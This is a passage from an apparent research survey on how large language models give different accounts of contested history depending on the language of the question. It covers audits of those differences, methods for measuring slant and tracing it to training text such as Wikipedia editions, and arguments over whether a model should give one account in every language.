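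Answers to a general question about what had happened also differed in emphasis. Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as Hebrew answers did, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as Arabic ones.

Steinert and Kazenwadel looked harder for the cause than most auditors. They searched Arabic newspapers from the days after each strike and compared the reported deaths with an academic database of conflict events. The two matched, so exaggeration in the Arabic press doesn't explain GPT-3.5's high figures in Arabic. In both languages, GPT-3.5 gave higher figures than the press did. Apparently it could not connect a particular strike with its death toll, and gave numbers from deadlier or more famous attacks.

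The search found a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A model trained on such coverage has few death tolls to repeat and may instead describe an event that Turkish writers did cover. It would then absorb a viewpoint from what the coverage omits, without any false statement in the training text. But the search covered no Hebrew or Kurdish newspapers, so it could not compare both sides' coverage of either conflict.

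GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A smaller GPT-4 test, using ten strikes from each conflict, found differences in the same direction, but nobody appears to have repeated the full study with a current model. Better models may match strikes to death tolls more reliably, which would reduce this source of error.

### Ukraine, past and present

A chatbot can get contested history wrong without favouring one side. In September 2023, for *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 answers with an account they had drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts. The best combination of chatbot and language matched that account only about half the time.

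Bard did worst in Russian, where inaccurate answers were almost twice as likely as in English or Ukrainian, while Bing Chat did worst in Ukrainian. If Russian text misled all the models in the same way, Russian would probably be the weakest language for each of them. Some of Bing Chat's errors in Ukrainian were irrelevant answers, which suggests that it didn't understand terms such as "Banderites" (followers of the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera). Answers about the massacre at Babyn Yar in Kyiv were usually accurate, but answers about less famous killings, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv, were less accurate.

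The team asked each question only once per language, so some of the variation could come from the way a chatbot's answers normally change when a question is repeated. The chatbots were also three years old by the time the study came out.

In a much larger audit about the current war, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three recent models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to rate their agreement with 20 statements in 112 languages. Ten statements expressed Russian arguments and ten Ukrainian ones. Each language's score is the average agreement with the Russian statements minus the average agreement with the Ukrainian ones. Scores can range from −100 to 100, and a negative score favours Ukraine.

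| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70 |
| Swedish | −54 |
| Russian | −45 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −43 |
| Sango | −27 |

Scores favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, including Russian. The gap between Ukrainian and Russian was substantial, at 25 points on a 200-point scale, but most other differences were small. When Chupilkin averaged the languages of each country, countries typically differed from the overall mean by only about 5 points. These differences still partly followed politics. Countries whose languages had scores more favourable to Ukraine tended to give it more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71), and their publics tended to view Russia less favourably (0.57).

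Chupilkin suggests that wartime messages from both sides may have spread into many languages and then into training data. But some of the apparent sympathy for Russia in languages with little text may simply be poor comprehension. A model with a weak grasp of a language may give middling ratings to everything, which pulls the score towards zero. This could explain why Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, scores further from the Ukrainian position than Russian does, even though Russian outlets publish far more in Russian than in Sango. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning score of any country, and that score depended heavily on Sango.

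### Language or developer?

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes bias triggered by the language of the question from bias that comes from a model's main training language and so appears whatever language the user writes in.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models from several countries to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The question did not mention politics. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked whether the writer seemed to view the person favourably.

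Answers in Russian were relatively favourable to figures who supported Russia or the Soviet Union and relatively critical of those who favoured the West. Answers in Chinese were relatively favourable to supporters of China's government. Answers in English, French and Spanish were very similar to one another. Models from different regions differed in similar ways. The most striking contrasts, such as the treatment of Hong Kong opposition politicians, came from comparing Chinese models asked in Chinese with American models asked in English, so both the developer and the language differed.

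The method resembles ordinary use, since people do ask chatbots who someone was. But it covers only people with Wikipedia summaries in all six languages, so it leaves out anyone known mainly in one language, whose description a narrow community is most likely to have shaped. The models also rated their own descriptions in the language they were written in, so a model might describe someone identically in two languages and rate the descriptions differently.

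In the audit of tensions between the United States and China, Guey and colleagues found that the developer's country, the language of the question and the topic had roughly equal effects. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China when questioned in Mandarin.

A developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict a model's preferences. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models pairs of national accounts of historical events and asked which was correct. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, preferred the American account to the Soviet one 64% of the time. GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account to the Chinese one in 81% of cases, based on 14 events. When the team labelled each account with the wrong country, GPT-4o-mini chose the American side in only 26% of cases and often rejected both accounts, so it was responding partly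 to the name of the country.

Filters and official standards can also produce differences. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, asked in Chinese and English. Answers scored lower the further they were from the position that Taiwan is sovereign, and several Western models scored lower in Chinese. The paper tentatively attributes this to Chinese-language training data, but also considers other causes, including an international standard for country names and censorship by the service that delivers the model's answers. Ten questions is a small sample.

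### Which differences are large, and which come from training text?

The audits use different scales, but their results can be sorted by how much a user would notice.

| Subject | Size of the difference between languages | What the audit shows about its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in airstrikes (GPT-3.5) | Large: about a third | Confusion between events, and probably gaps in news coverage |
| Mentions of Popov | Large: 37 points | A link with commemoration, but no cause |
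| Mentions of the average claimant | Small: about 6 points | The length of Wikipedia articles explains little of it |
| Three statements on Romanian history | Large, though forced choices exaggerate it | Nothing |
| Territorial disputes (GPT-4) | Moderate: 14 points | Nothing for GPT-4, though most of the older open models tested had a gap before post-training |
| The war in Ukraine, Ukrainian against Russian | Moderate: 25 points out of 200 | Nothing |
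| The war in Ukraine, most other languages | Small: about 5 points out of 200 | Nothing, and weak comprehension could explain some of it |

Most of these audits tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Li and colleagues also tested four older open models before and after post-training. In three of them, the language gap on territorial disputes was already there after pretraining, and post-training narrowed it, for example from 94% to 37% in the larger of two BLOOM models. In the fourth, the larger of two mT5 models, the gap widened from 2% to 9%.

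Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made the same comparison for seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from American, French and Chinese developers. They described invented disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which side had acted less justifiably, which cancelled out a preference for the first answer or the first country named.

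Before post-training, most of the models were close to neutral in English. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1. Alibaba had pretrained it largely on Chinese text, so its neutrality before post-training is evidence against the idea that a large amount of text from one country is enough to make a model openly take that country's side.

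Before any post-training, all seven models were slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. If language had no effect, all seven would shift in the same direction only about once in 64 tries. However, the French model Mistral's reading at that stage was unreliable because the model gave almost no probability to either of the answers offered, and the version of the Chinese model GLM released as untuned may already have had some post-training. In the other five, the average shift was small, enough to raise the probability of the answer favouring China from 50% to about 54%. After post-training, the shift was larger in some models and reversed in two, and Bladon and Bent could not show that post-training had increased it overall.

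That small early shift may come from the pretraining text, since post-training had not yet happened. It may also come from how the questions were written. A language model had translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and into French in the style of AFP, the French news agency. A model that continues text in the style it is given might favour China because the question read like a Chinese state report. The disputes were also invented and set in the present, so the models could not have learned an account of them to repeat.

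In an experiment by Waight and colleagues, adding Chinese state news to a model's pretraining made its answers more favourable to China. This only partly conflicts with the finding that bias comes from post-training. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a multiple-choice question may miss a preference that would appear in a written answer. A developer's choices could also determine which side a model takes when it has to pick one, while the pretraining text could determine the names, causes and death tolls it uses when it describes the events.

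## How can a slanted answer be measured and traced to its source?

To show that a narrow community shaped a model's account of the past, researchers have to measure the slant in the model's answers, find the same slant in the community's text, and show that the text caused the answers. They have workable tools for measuring slant, but the results depend heavily on who or what scores the answers. Showing causation usually requires training a model, so few studies attempt it.

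### Making answers comparable

Suppose researchers suspect that a model repeats the local historical society's account of Ostrel, the invented town whose capture in 1684 some call a liberation. Asking "Who liberated Ostrel?" would give the model the disputed word, so they ask "What happened at Ostrel in 1684?" in both languages.

They also need questions about details that only one account includes. Ki and colleagues had a language model write such questions for their test with conflicting Wikipedia articles. They gave it a passage from a non-English article, the title of the English counterpart and a note on what the English article lacked, and asked for a realistic question with its correct answer. A model that answers such a question without looking anything up must have learned the detail from something other than the English article.

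A second translator should then translate each question back into the original language without seeing the original wording. This exposes shifts such as "capture" becoming "conquest". The scoring method needs a similar check. In their study of persuasive wording in Russian and English Wikipedia, Li and colleagues ranked the Russian articles by how persuasive they were, then translated them into English and ranked them again. The overlap between the two rankings was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 between the original Russian and original English articles. If translation alone had lowered the overlap to 0.29, the method would have been measuring the language rather than the content.

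Researchers need to run each question many times. If a model writes the local word for "liberation" in 80% of its local-language answers and "liberation" in 50% of its English ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. With 20 runs in each language, the margin of error on that gap is about 28 points, and with 100 runs it is about 13. Repeating one question doesn't show how the model treats other sieges, so researchers also need to ask about many events.

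Some of the gap may have nothing to do with Ostrel, because the local language may use its word for "liberation" more loosely than English does. To find out, researchers can ask about a control topic, such as a siege of the same period in which the language's speakers took no part:

adjusted gap = (gap between languages on Ostrel) − (gap between languages on the control siege)

If the model uses the word for the control siege in 35% of local answers and 25% of English ones, the adjusted gap is 30 − 10 = 20 points.

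Finally, raters who know that an answer was given in the local language may find nationalism because they expect it. Researchers can prevent this by translating the answers into one language, as Waight and colleagues did when they compared answers about China's government. If only one set is machine-translated, raters may recognise it by its awkward phrasing, so it is safer to translate both sets into a third language.

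### Consistent and wrong

Researchers can score the answers by how well they agree between languages, how closely they match a reference account, or how many facts from a list they cover. Agreement is the easiest to measure because nobody has to decide what the right answer is. BorderLines, the test about disputed territories, used agreement for this reason.

The table compares three invented models. A full account of Ostrel would give five facts: the date, the earlier rulers, the number killed, the expulsion of half the townspeople and the rebuilding of the bridge. Agreement is the number of facts a model gives in both languages divided by the number it gives in at least one.

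| Model | Facts in the local answer | Facts in the English answer | Agreement | Coverage in each language | Closer to whose account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Date, bridge | Date, bridge | 100% | 40% | The historical society's |
| B | Date, deaths, expulsion | Date, deaths, expulsion | 100% | 60% | The townspeople's |
| C | Date, rulers, deaths, bridge | Date, rulers, deaths, expulsion | 60% | 80% | The society's in the local language, the townspeople's in English |

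Models A and B score perfectly on agreement and C scores worst, although C gives readers the most information. Model A is consistent but misleading, because it leaves out the expulsion in every language. Model C tells only people who ask in English about the expulsion, a fault that the coverage score doesn't show.

Coverage also doesn't measure wording. A model could give all five facts and still call the event a liberation throughout. Comparing the answer with a reference account can detect this, but the result then depends on who wrote the reference.

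English Wikipedia is a convenient reference, but *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of its facts contradict another fact in the same edition. At that rate, a reference account of 50 randomly chosen facts would have about an 80% chance of including at least one contradicted fact. Software can't reliably remove these facts, because the best automatic system, given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, would identify the contradicted one only about 75% of the time.

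### A test with 500 contested events

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested models against reference accounts of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event in their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or movement had promoted. A language model then turned each event into 11 types of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five medium-sized models answered all 5,500 requests.

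Three model judges compared each answer with the factual and revisionist accounts and voted on whether it was closer to the factual one. With neutral requests, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral-7B) of answers failed this test. When the requests openly asked for the revisionist version, between 80.7% and 96.9% failed. Those higher figures are weak evidence of inherited framing because they mainly measure how readily a model follows instructions.

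Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failed answers to neutral requests, depending on the model, presented the revisionist account as true. More often, the answers softened or left out the worst facts. The judges found this in 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures.

The failure rate also includes problems unrelated to revisionism. One model was asked to write a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The intended event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded, but the request didn't name it. The model described a dam burst that never happened. Soviet officials had played down the real disaster, but the model invented an event rather than repeating their account.

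Failure rates also varied with the type of request. Museum labels and social media posts had some of the highest, but a label of 80 words or a post of 280 characters has little room for detail. Debate arguments also did badly, even though the prompts called for both sides.

The geographical coverage is much narrower than the number of countries suggests. China, Russia (with the Soviet Union), Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines supply 84% of the events. Guinea's failure rate is almost the same as Croatia's 38%, but it is based on 50 events rather than two, so it is much better evidence of a weakness. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models may do worse where there is little good documentation in English. They didn't compare languages, so the test can't show whether asking in another language would produce a different account.

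No historian helped to write the reference accounts, which rely mostly on English-language or Western academic sources. One published example dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960 in its title and to 1968 in its factual account. The team released all the accounts so that others can correct them.

### How much the judge matters

The three judges often disagreed about the same answers. For three of the five models, the table shows the percentage of answers to neutral requests that each judge marked as failing.

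| Model tested | Qwen3 as judge | GPT-5-nano as judge | Gemma 3 as judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 7.9% | 16.0% | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3% | 17.2% | 28.2% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.2% | 21.2% | 25.6% | 13.9% |

The most lenient and strictest judges' scores for GPT-4.1-mini differ by 20 points, almost as much as the 21 points between the best and worst models in the majority vote. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge affects the scores but not how the models compare. This holds for the best and worst models, but Gemma 3 ranked Qwen3-32B ahead of GPT-4.1-mini, while the other two judges ranked it behind.

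Five graduate students in language technology checked 30 of the answers. The judges' majority verdict matched the students' in 86% of cases. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be between about 70% and 95%. The students also aren't historians, so their agreement is limited evidence that a verdict is right.

Two judges can report such different rates for the same answers because their error rates differ. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are slanted. A hypothetical lenient judge flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the fair answers, so it reports that 9.8% of all answers are slanted. A strict judge flags 95% of the slanted answers and wrongly flags 20% of the fair ones, so it reports 27.5%.

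share failed = (share of slanted answers caught × true rate) + (share of fair answers wrongly failed × (1 − true rate))

The lenient judge reports 9.8% and the strict one 27.5%. About two-thirds of the answers that the strict judge fails are fair, because there are nine times as many fair answers to make mistakes on. If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards:

true rate = (share failed − share of fair answers wrongly failed) ÷ (share of slanted answers caught − share of fair answers wrongly failed)

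For the strict judge, this is (27.5 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20), or 10%. The lenient judge's figures give the same result. To learn the error rates, researchers need people who know the history to score a separate, good-sized sample of answers in each language, since a judge may make more errors on subtle wording in a language it handles less well.

The errors can be very large. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about persuasive techniques in a collection of news paragraphs, it found none in 12.3% of the paragraphs, while trained human annotators had found none in 59%. GPT-4 reported 6,286 appeals to authority, compared with the annotators' 179.

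A language model used as a judge may also share the slant it is supposed to detect. Johnson and colleagues urge caution about using language models to assess Wikipedia's neutrality, partly because nearly all commercial models were trained on Wikipedia. If the judge learned that "liberation" is the ordinary name for what happened at Ostrel, it may give a neutral rating to an answer that uses the word. Using several judges helps only if they were trained on different text.

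### Measuring slant in the source articles

A language edition can't be the source of a slanted answer if it doesn't contain the slant, so researchers need to compare its articles with those of other editions.

Close reading produces the most detailed comparison. Rogers and Sendijarevic (2012), in *Neutral or National Point of View?*, compared articles on the Srebrenica massacre across Wikipedia's language editions. They examined the titles, contents lists, details, references, images and discussion pages, and the names and locations of the editors. They concluded that the articles expressed national rather than neutral points of view, and they attributed the Bosnian, Dutch and Serbian accounts to particular sets of editors and the sources those editors used. Automatic methods usually miss this link between a text and a community, but nobody could read thousands of articles this closely.

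Comparing titles alone is much faster. *Wikipedia and Culture of Remembrance* did this for articles on war crimes in the Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian editions. Titles about the Second World War, when the three nations fought a common struggle, were more alike than titles about the breakup of Yugoslavia, some of which contradicted each other. But comparing titles can miss a serious slant. The best-known distortions in the captured Croatian edition concerned the Second World War and were in the text of articles such as the one on Jasenovac.

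Researchers can find omissions by comparing articles fact by fact across languages. Samir, Park and colleagues (2024) developed InfoGap for this in *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages*. GPT-4 splits each article into single facts. For each fact, software picks the two facts in the other language's article that are closest in meaning, and GPT-4 checks whether either conveys the same information. InfoGap scored between 0.78 and 0.90 against human labels, where 1 means no misses and no false matches.

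Samir and colleagues applied InfoGap to about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people. On average, the English biographies lacked 34% of the content in the Russian ones. The facts in both versions were also disproportionately negative, which suggests selective emphasis even where each fact is correct. The same method could have flagged that the captured Croatian edition's article on Glina omitted the wartime massacres there, if another edition mentioned them.

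Another approach compares the overall meaning of two articles. Software called an encoder does for whole texts what word vectors do for words, and it places similar meanings close together even across languages. Encoders handle some pairs of languages better than others, though. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, measured this with articles on subjects such as chemical elements, numbers and colours, which editions have little reason to dispute. The average distance ranged from 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. The correction works like the control siege:

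calibrated distance = (distance between two articles) − (average distance between the same two editions' articles on undisputed subjects)

If the Hindi and Chinese articles on a war are 0.40 apart, their calibrated distance is only 0.011. If the Persian and Indonesian articles are 0.20 apart, their calibrated distance is 0.093, so they differ more even though their uncorrected distance is half as large.

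Chen applied this to the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts in 20 editions, not including Croatian. Articles on censorship were unusually far apart (0.108), while those on democracy were closer together than articles on undisputed subjects (−0.068). Two other encoders ranked the concepts similarly but gave different effect sizes. For example, the average for religious concepts was 0.034 with the first encoder but only 0.010 and 0.004 with the others. No one has checked these distances against human judgements. A large distance also doesn't show which edition is slanted, or whether the editions disagree, since they may only emphasise different aspects of a subject.

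Researchers may also want to know whether an edition treats its own nation's battles differently from others. The home battles may be larger or more recent, which could make their articles differ even without bias. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2022) dealt with a similar problem in biographies. The word "footballer" is more common in articles about men, mainly because more of the footballers on Wikipedia are men. The study paired each biography with one about a person who differed in the trait under study but shared as many other Wikipedia categories as possible, giving more weight to rare categories. Researchers could similarly pair each home battle with one from elsewhere that matches it in period, size and outcome.

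Johnson and colleagues, whose 2025 guidance covers research on Wikipedia's neutrality, recommend choosing the comparison to suit the subject. News is a better comparison for recent events, textbooks or expert encyclopedias for history, and other language editions for topics specific to a culture. They also advise using several measures and reporting all of them, because each has blind spots:

- Software that scores how positive or negative a text is may give a neutral report of someone's death a negative score.
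- Lists of partisan phrases miss articles that don't use them. In one study, 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on American politics contained none of the listed phrases.
- A study of single articles can miss a slant across a whole subject. Each article may be balanced while the edition has articles on the crimes of only one side.

They also distinguish a slant in the available sources from a slant in how editors choose among them. A model trained on the article would learn the same omission either way.

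### Working back from an answer to the text

When a model's training collection is open, researchers can search it for the wording of an answer. Suppose a model calls the events of 1684 "the third liberation of Ostrel". Researchers could use a searchable index to list every page containing that phrase and count how many came from the encyclopedia, copies of it or unrelated sites. This method resembles the phrase matching that found Chinese state media in training data, except that the search starts from the model's answer. It works best when the answer contains something distinctive, such as an unusual name or a wrong number.

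Searching the training data can find pages the model could have learned a slanted answer from, but it can't show which of them influenced the answer. It also misses pages that make the same claim in other words. If the training data is secret, outsiders can only test what the model has memorised.

Researchers can also compare the overall leaning of the training data with the model's. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the open training data of several models and found that all the datasets leaned left. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own, in most cases even before post-training. Such a correlation can't show that a leaning came from a particular community, because many authors may hold the same view.

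Influence estimates come closer to identifying a cause. During training, each document changes the model's parameters slightly in some direction. The simpler methods compare that direction with the change that would make a given text more likely, and give the document a high score if the two are similar. More expensive methods follow a document's effects through the whole training run to estimate what would have happened without it:

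influence of a document ≈ (prediction error without the document) − (prediction error with it)

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used both kinds of method to study the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The group had made 125 edits to 115 articles. The simpler method used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to compare 36 sections on animal welfare from those articles with 36 other sections from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, the group's sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring documents. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so they didn't score highly on animal welfare just because they were longer or better written.

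For the more computationally demanding method, the team trained a smaller model five times on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, changing the order of the documents each time. In every run, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare all came from the group, compared with four to six of the ten for general questions. Passages with specific details and dates, such as a company's pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens, ranked highly more often than brief statements of a politician's position.

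The team also trained a separate copy of the model on each set of passages and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. On the animal welfare text, perplexity fell from 11.9 to 8.4 in the copy trained on the group's passages but rose to 12.4 in the copy trained on random ones.

This is good evidence that a few volunteers' text can affect how well a model predicts text on their subject, but much weaker evidence about viewpoint. The random passages used for comparison were about other subjects, so a meat company's account of animal welfare might have had a similar effect. A test of framing needs two texts on the same subject, but Brazilek and colleagues chose not to use the articles' earlier versions as the comparison because they overlapped too much with the edited ones. The team also measured prediction, not the answers a chatbot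 would give.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest commercial models. They base this on the amounts of text used to pretrain large and small models. But in their experiment, the editing group's passages made up half of the 236 documents in the additional training, a far larger share than they could have in any commercial collection. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with animal welfare organisations and that one of them belongs to the group that made the edits, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

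### A before-and-after test with Croatian Wikipedia

Searches of research preprints found no study that traces a model's answers to a captured language edition, though one may exist elsewhere. The comparison suggested earlier, between models trained on the Croatian edition's text from before and after its reform, would be such a study.

Researchers would start with an open model that has seen little Croatian and train two copies on the same Croatian web pages, adding the 2019 version of Croatian Wikipedia to one and the 2023 version to the other. They would use only articles that existed on both dates, so that the second copy wouldn't also learn from new ones. They would also remove copies of Wikipedia articles from the web pages, so that the 2023 model couldn't learn the 2019 text from them. Both models would then get the same post-training, and the researchers would repeat the procedure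 five times with the documents in different orders.

The table shows what the results might look like. All the numbers are invented.

| What the answer does | Language of the question | Trained on the 2019 edition | Trained on the 2023 edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls Jasenovac an extermination camp | Croatian | 42% | 81% | 39 points |
| Gives a death toll above 80,000 | Croatian | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
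| Calls Jasenovac an extermination camp | English | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Calls the Srebrenica massacre genocide | Croatian | 84% | 86% | 2 points |
| Gives the correct symbol for a chemical element | Croatian | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

These results would mean that the edition changed the model's account of Jasenovac in Croatian but hardly affected its answers in English. Srebrenica and chemistry are the control topics because the captured edition already called Srebrenica a genocide and its administrators had no reason to distort chemistry. If answers on those topics had also improved by 39 points, the newer edition might simply have taught the model better Croatian.

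The five repeats would show whether the main result was luck. If the differences were 31, 36, 39, 43 and 46 points, the average would be 39, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32 to 46. If they ranged from −20 to 90, the same average would be weak evidence of a real difference.

To find out which articles were responsible, the team could train another copy on the 2019 edition, replacing only the articles on the Second World War with their 2023 versions. If that copy's answers about Jasenovac matched those of the 2023 copy, the rewritten articles would be enough to explain the change.

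The encyclopedia would need to make up a realistic share of the training text. Croatian Wikipedia's 213,000 articles are equivalent to about 3.4% of the 6.2 million Croatian documents in FineWeb2. The team could run the test at that share and again with the encyclopedia repeated until it made up, say, 30% of the Croatian text. If the difference were 39 points at 30% but only 4 points at 3.4%, a model could learn the edition's slant, but the effect would matter mainly to developers who weight Wikipedia heavily.

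Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because a small model might fail to learn anything from a single article. The team could check this by adding an article about an invented siege to both editions, calling the siege a "liberation" in one and a "sack" in the other. If the copies of the model described the siege the same way, the test would be too weak to detect an effect of the Jasenovac article.

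Even a large difference wouldn't prove that a particular commercial chatbot learned its description of Jasenovac from the captured edition. Its developer could check by searching the training data and repeating part of the training without the old articles, but outsiders could only look for distinctive traces. One might be the claim that 1,654 people died in the camp, which the edition took from Roman Leljak. But a model that repeated the number could also have learned it from Leljak's publications or press reports about them.

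## Should a model give the same account of history in every language?

A researcher who shows that a model answers differently in Croatian and English still has to decide whether the difference is a fault. Some writers want the same answer in every language. Others would let emphasis, names and examples vary as long as the facts stay the same. A third group wants the model to report the competing accounts and who holds them, and some writers doubt that any answer can be neutral. Facts, such as how many people died, should be the same in every language, but requiring uniform names and judgements works badly.

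### The case for one answer

What happened in 1684 at Ostrel, the invented town, doesn't depend on the language of the question. If a model gives two people different death tolls for the same event, at least one toll is wrong.

Some medical researchers hold the strictest version of the view that a model's answers should not vary by language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes tests that assume a correct answer is the same in every language and count any divergence as failure. One of them, XLingHealth, translates English reference answers into other languages and treats a departure from them as a danger to patients.

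*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) extends the argument to subjective cultural questions. A model shouldn't change its stance just because the language has changed, if it has the same information about the user. A user who mentions living in Mexico gives the model a reason to choose Mexican examples in any language, but writing in Spanish isn't enough of a reason, because the user could be Mexican, Argentine or a student in Ohio.

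Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call a similar standard "uniform neutrality" and define it as

answer to a question, given background information K ≈ answer to the same question, given background information L

Here K could be "the user wrote in Hungarian" and L "the user wrote in Romanian".

Some models already come close to answering consistently across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports a test of eight models on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral did so on only 50.0%. But a model can also be consistent because it favors the same answer in every language, whatever the question. Grok's answers agreed on 83.3% of the votes, yet it voted "yes" only 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the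 language, while most of the other models did so about half the time.

### The case for adapting to the audience

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct answer can still serve its readers badly. A model may follow English conventions even in French or Romanian, which have plenty of training text. A Brazilian reader may also need a sentence explaining what the Treaty of Trianon was, which a Hungarian reader already knows.

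OpenAI has adopted a version of this position. According to its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires the company to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why.

Framing consists of emphasis, names and omissions, so a rule that fixed only the facts would permit most inherited framing. A Dutch answer about Srebrenica could spend four paragraphs on the Dutch soldiers and one on the 8,000 dead, and every sentence would pass a fact-check. OpenAI's rule is stricter because it also protects the balance of facts, but someone has to judge what balance requires. One practical test is to translate the answer and ask whether its new readers would learn of the same main events.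 Under this test, an answer may add local detail but may not omit the expulsion of half of Ostrel's townspeople.

Fisher and colleagues also describe a much looser approach, "reflective neutrality", which gives each user a model that shares their bias. They rate it well for usefulness and user choice but badly for fairness and safety. Under this approach, descendants of the army would read that Ostrel was liberated, while descendants of the expelled townspeople would read that it was sacked.

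### The case for reporting who says what

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule, editors describe a dispute without settling it. Fisher and colleagues call the equivalent for AI "reasonable pluralism", in which an answer presents all the reasonable viewpoints. They relate it to "Overton pluralism", which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024 in research on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people with different values. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.

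When a model can't give the same verdict on an event in every language, it can still give the same account by attributing each view to its source. For example, "The local historical society calls it a liberation" is true in every language. Attribution also makes partisan sources useful, because a government that gives a biased account of a war is still a reliable source on its own position, as Johnson and colleagues note.

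Presenting every reasonable view makes answers longer, and it is unclear which views count as reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls, from whom Fisher and colleagues take the term, kept it vague on purpose. The Overton window is also a poor guide to contested history because it differs between countries. If denying a massacre is respectable in one country, a model that followed that country's window would present denial as reasonable in its language. A single worldwide window would avoid this, but someone would have to define it.

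### The doubt that any answer is neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. The middle of a spectrum is also a position, and silence tends to favour the stronger side. No one can fully verify a developer's intentions or predict an answer's effects.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recalls Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A developer could apply the same rules to both accounts of Ostrel and intend to favour neither, but mentioning the expulsion would still weaken the historical society's case, and leaving it out would strengthen it.

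This is a good reason to distrust a developer who calls a model unbiased, but some answers are still less partial than others. Fisher and colleagues themselves adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An answer that mentions both the rebuilt bridge and the expulsion is less partial than one that mentions only the bridge.

### Four questions

The table applies each position to an established atrocity, a disputed territory's name, a claim to have been first, and a moral judgement.

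| Question | One answer everywhere | Adapted to the audience | Accounts with their holders | What a sceptic would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was Jasenovac? | A concentration and extermination camp where more than 83,000 people died | The same, with different background | The same, with denial described as denial | The finding helps one side politically, which is no reason to soften it |
| What are the islands that Britain and Argentina dispute called? | A single name, which takes a side | "Falklands" in English, "Malvinas" in Spanish | Both names and both claims | Even the order of the names matters |
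| Who invented radio? | One inventor, under one definition | Popov in Russian, Marconi in Italian | Each claimant, with what he did first | Whoever picks the definition picks the winner |
| Was the Treaty of Trianon unjust? | One verdict | The verdict that local readers expect | The arguments and who makes them | The choice of facts already suggests a verdict |

A model should clearly give the same account of Jasenovac in every language. A Croatian reader may need less explanation of who the Ustaše were, but should get the same death toll as anyone else.

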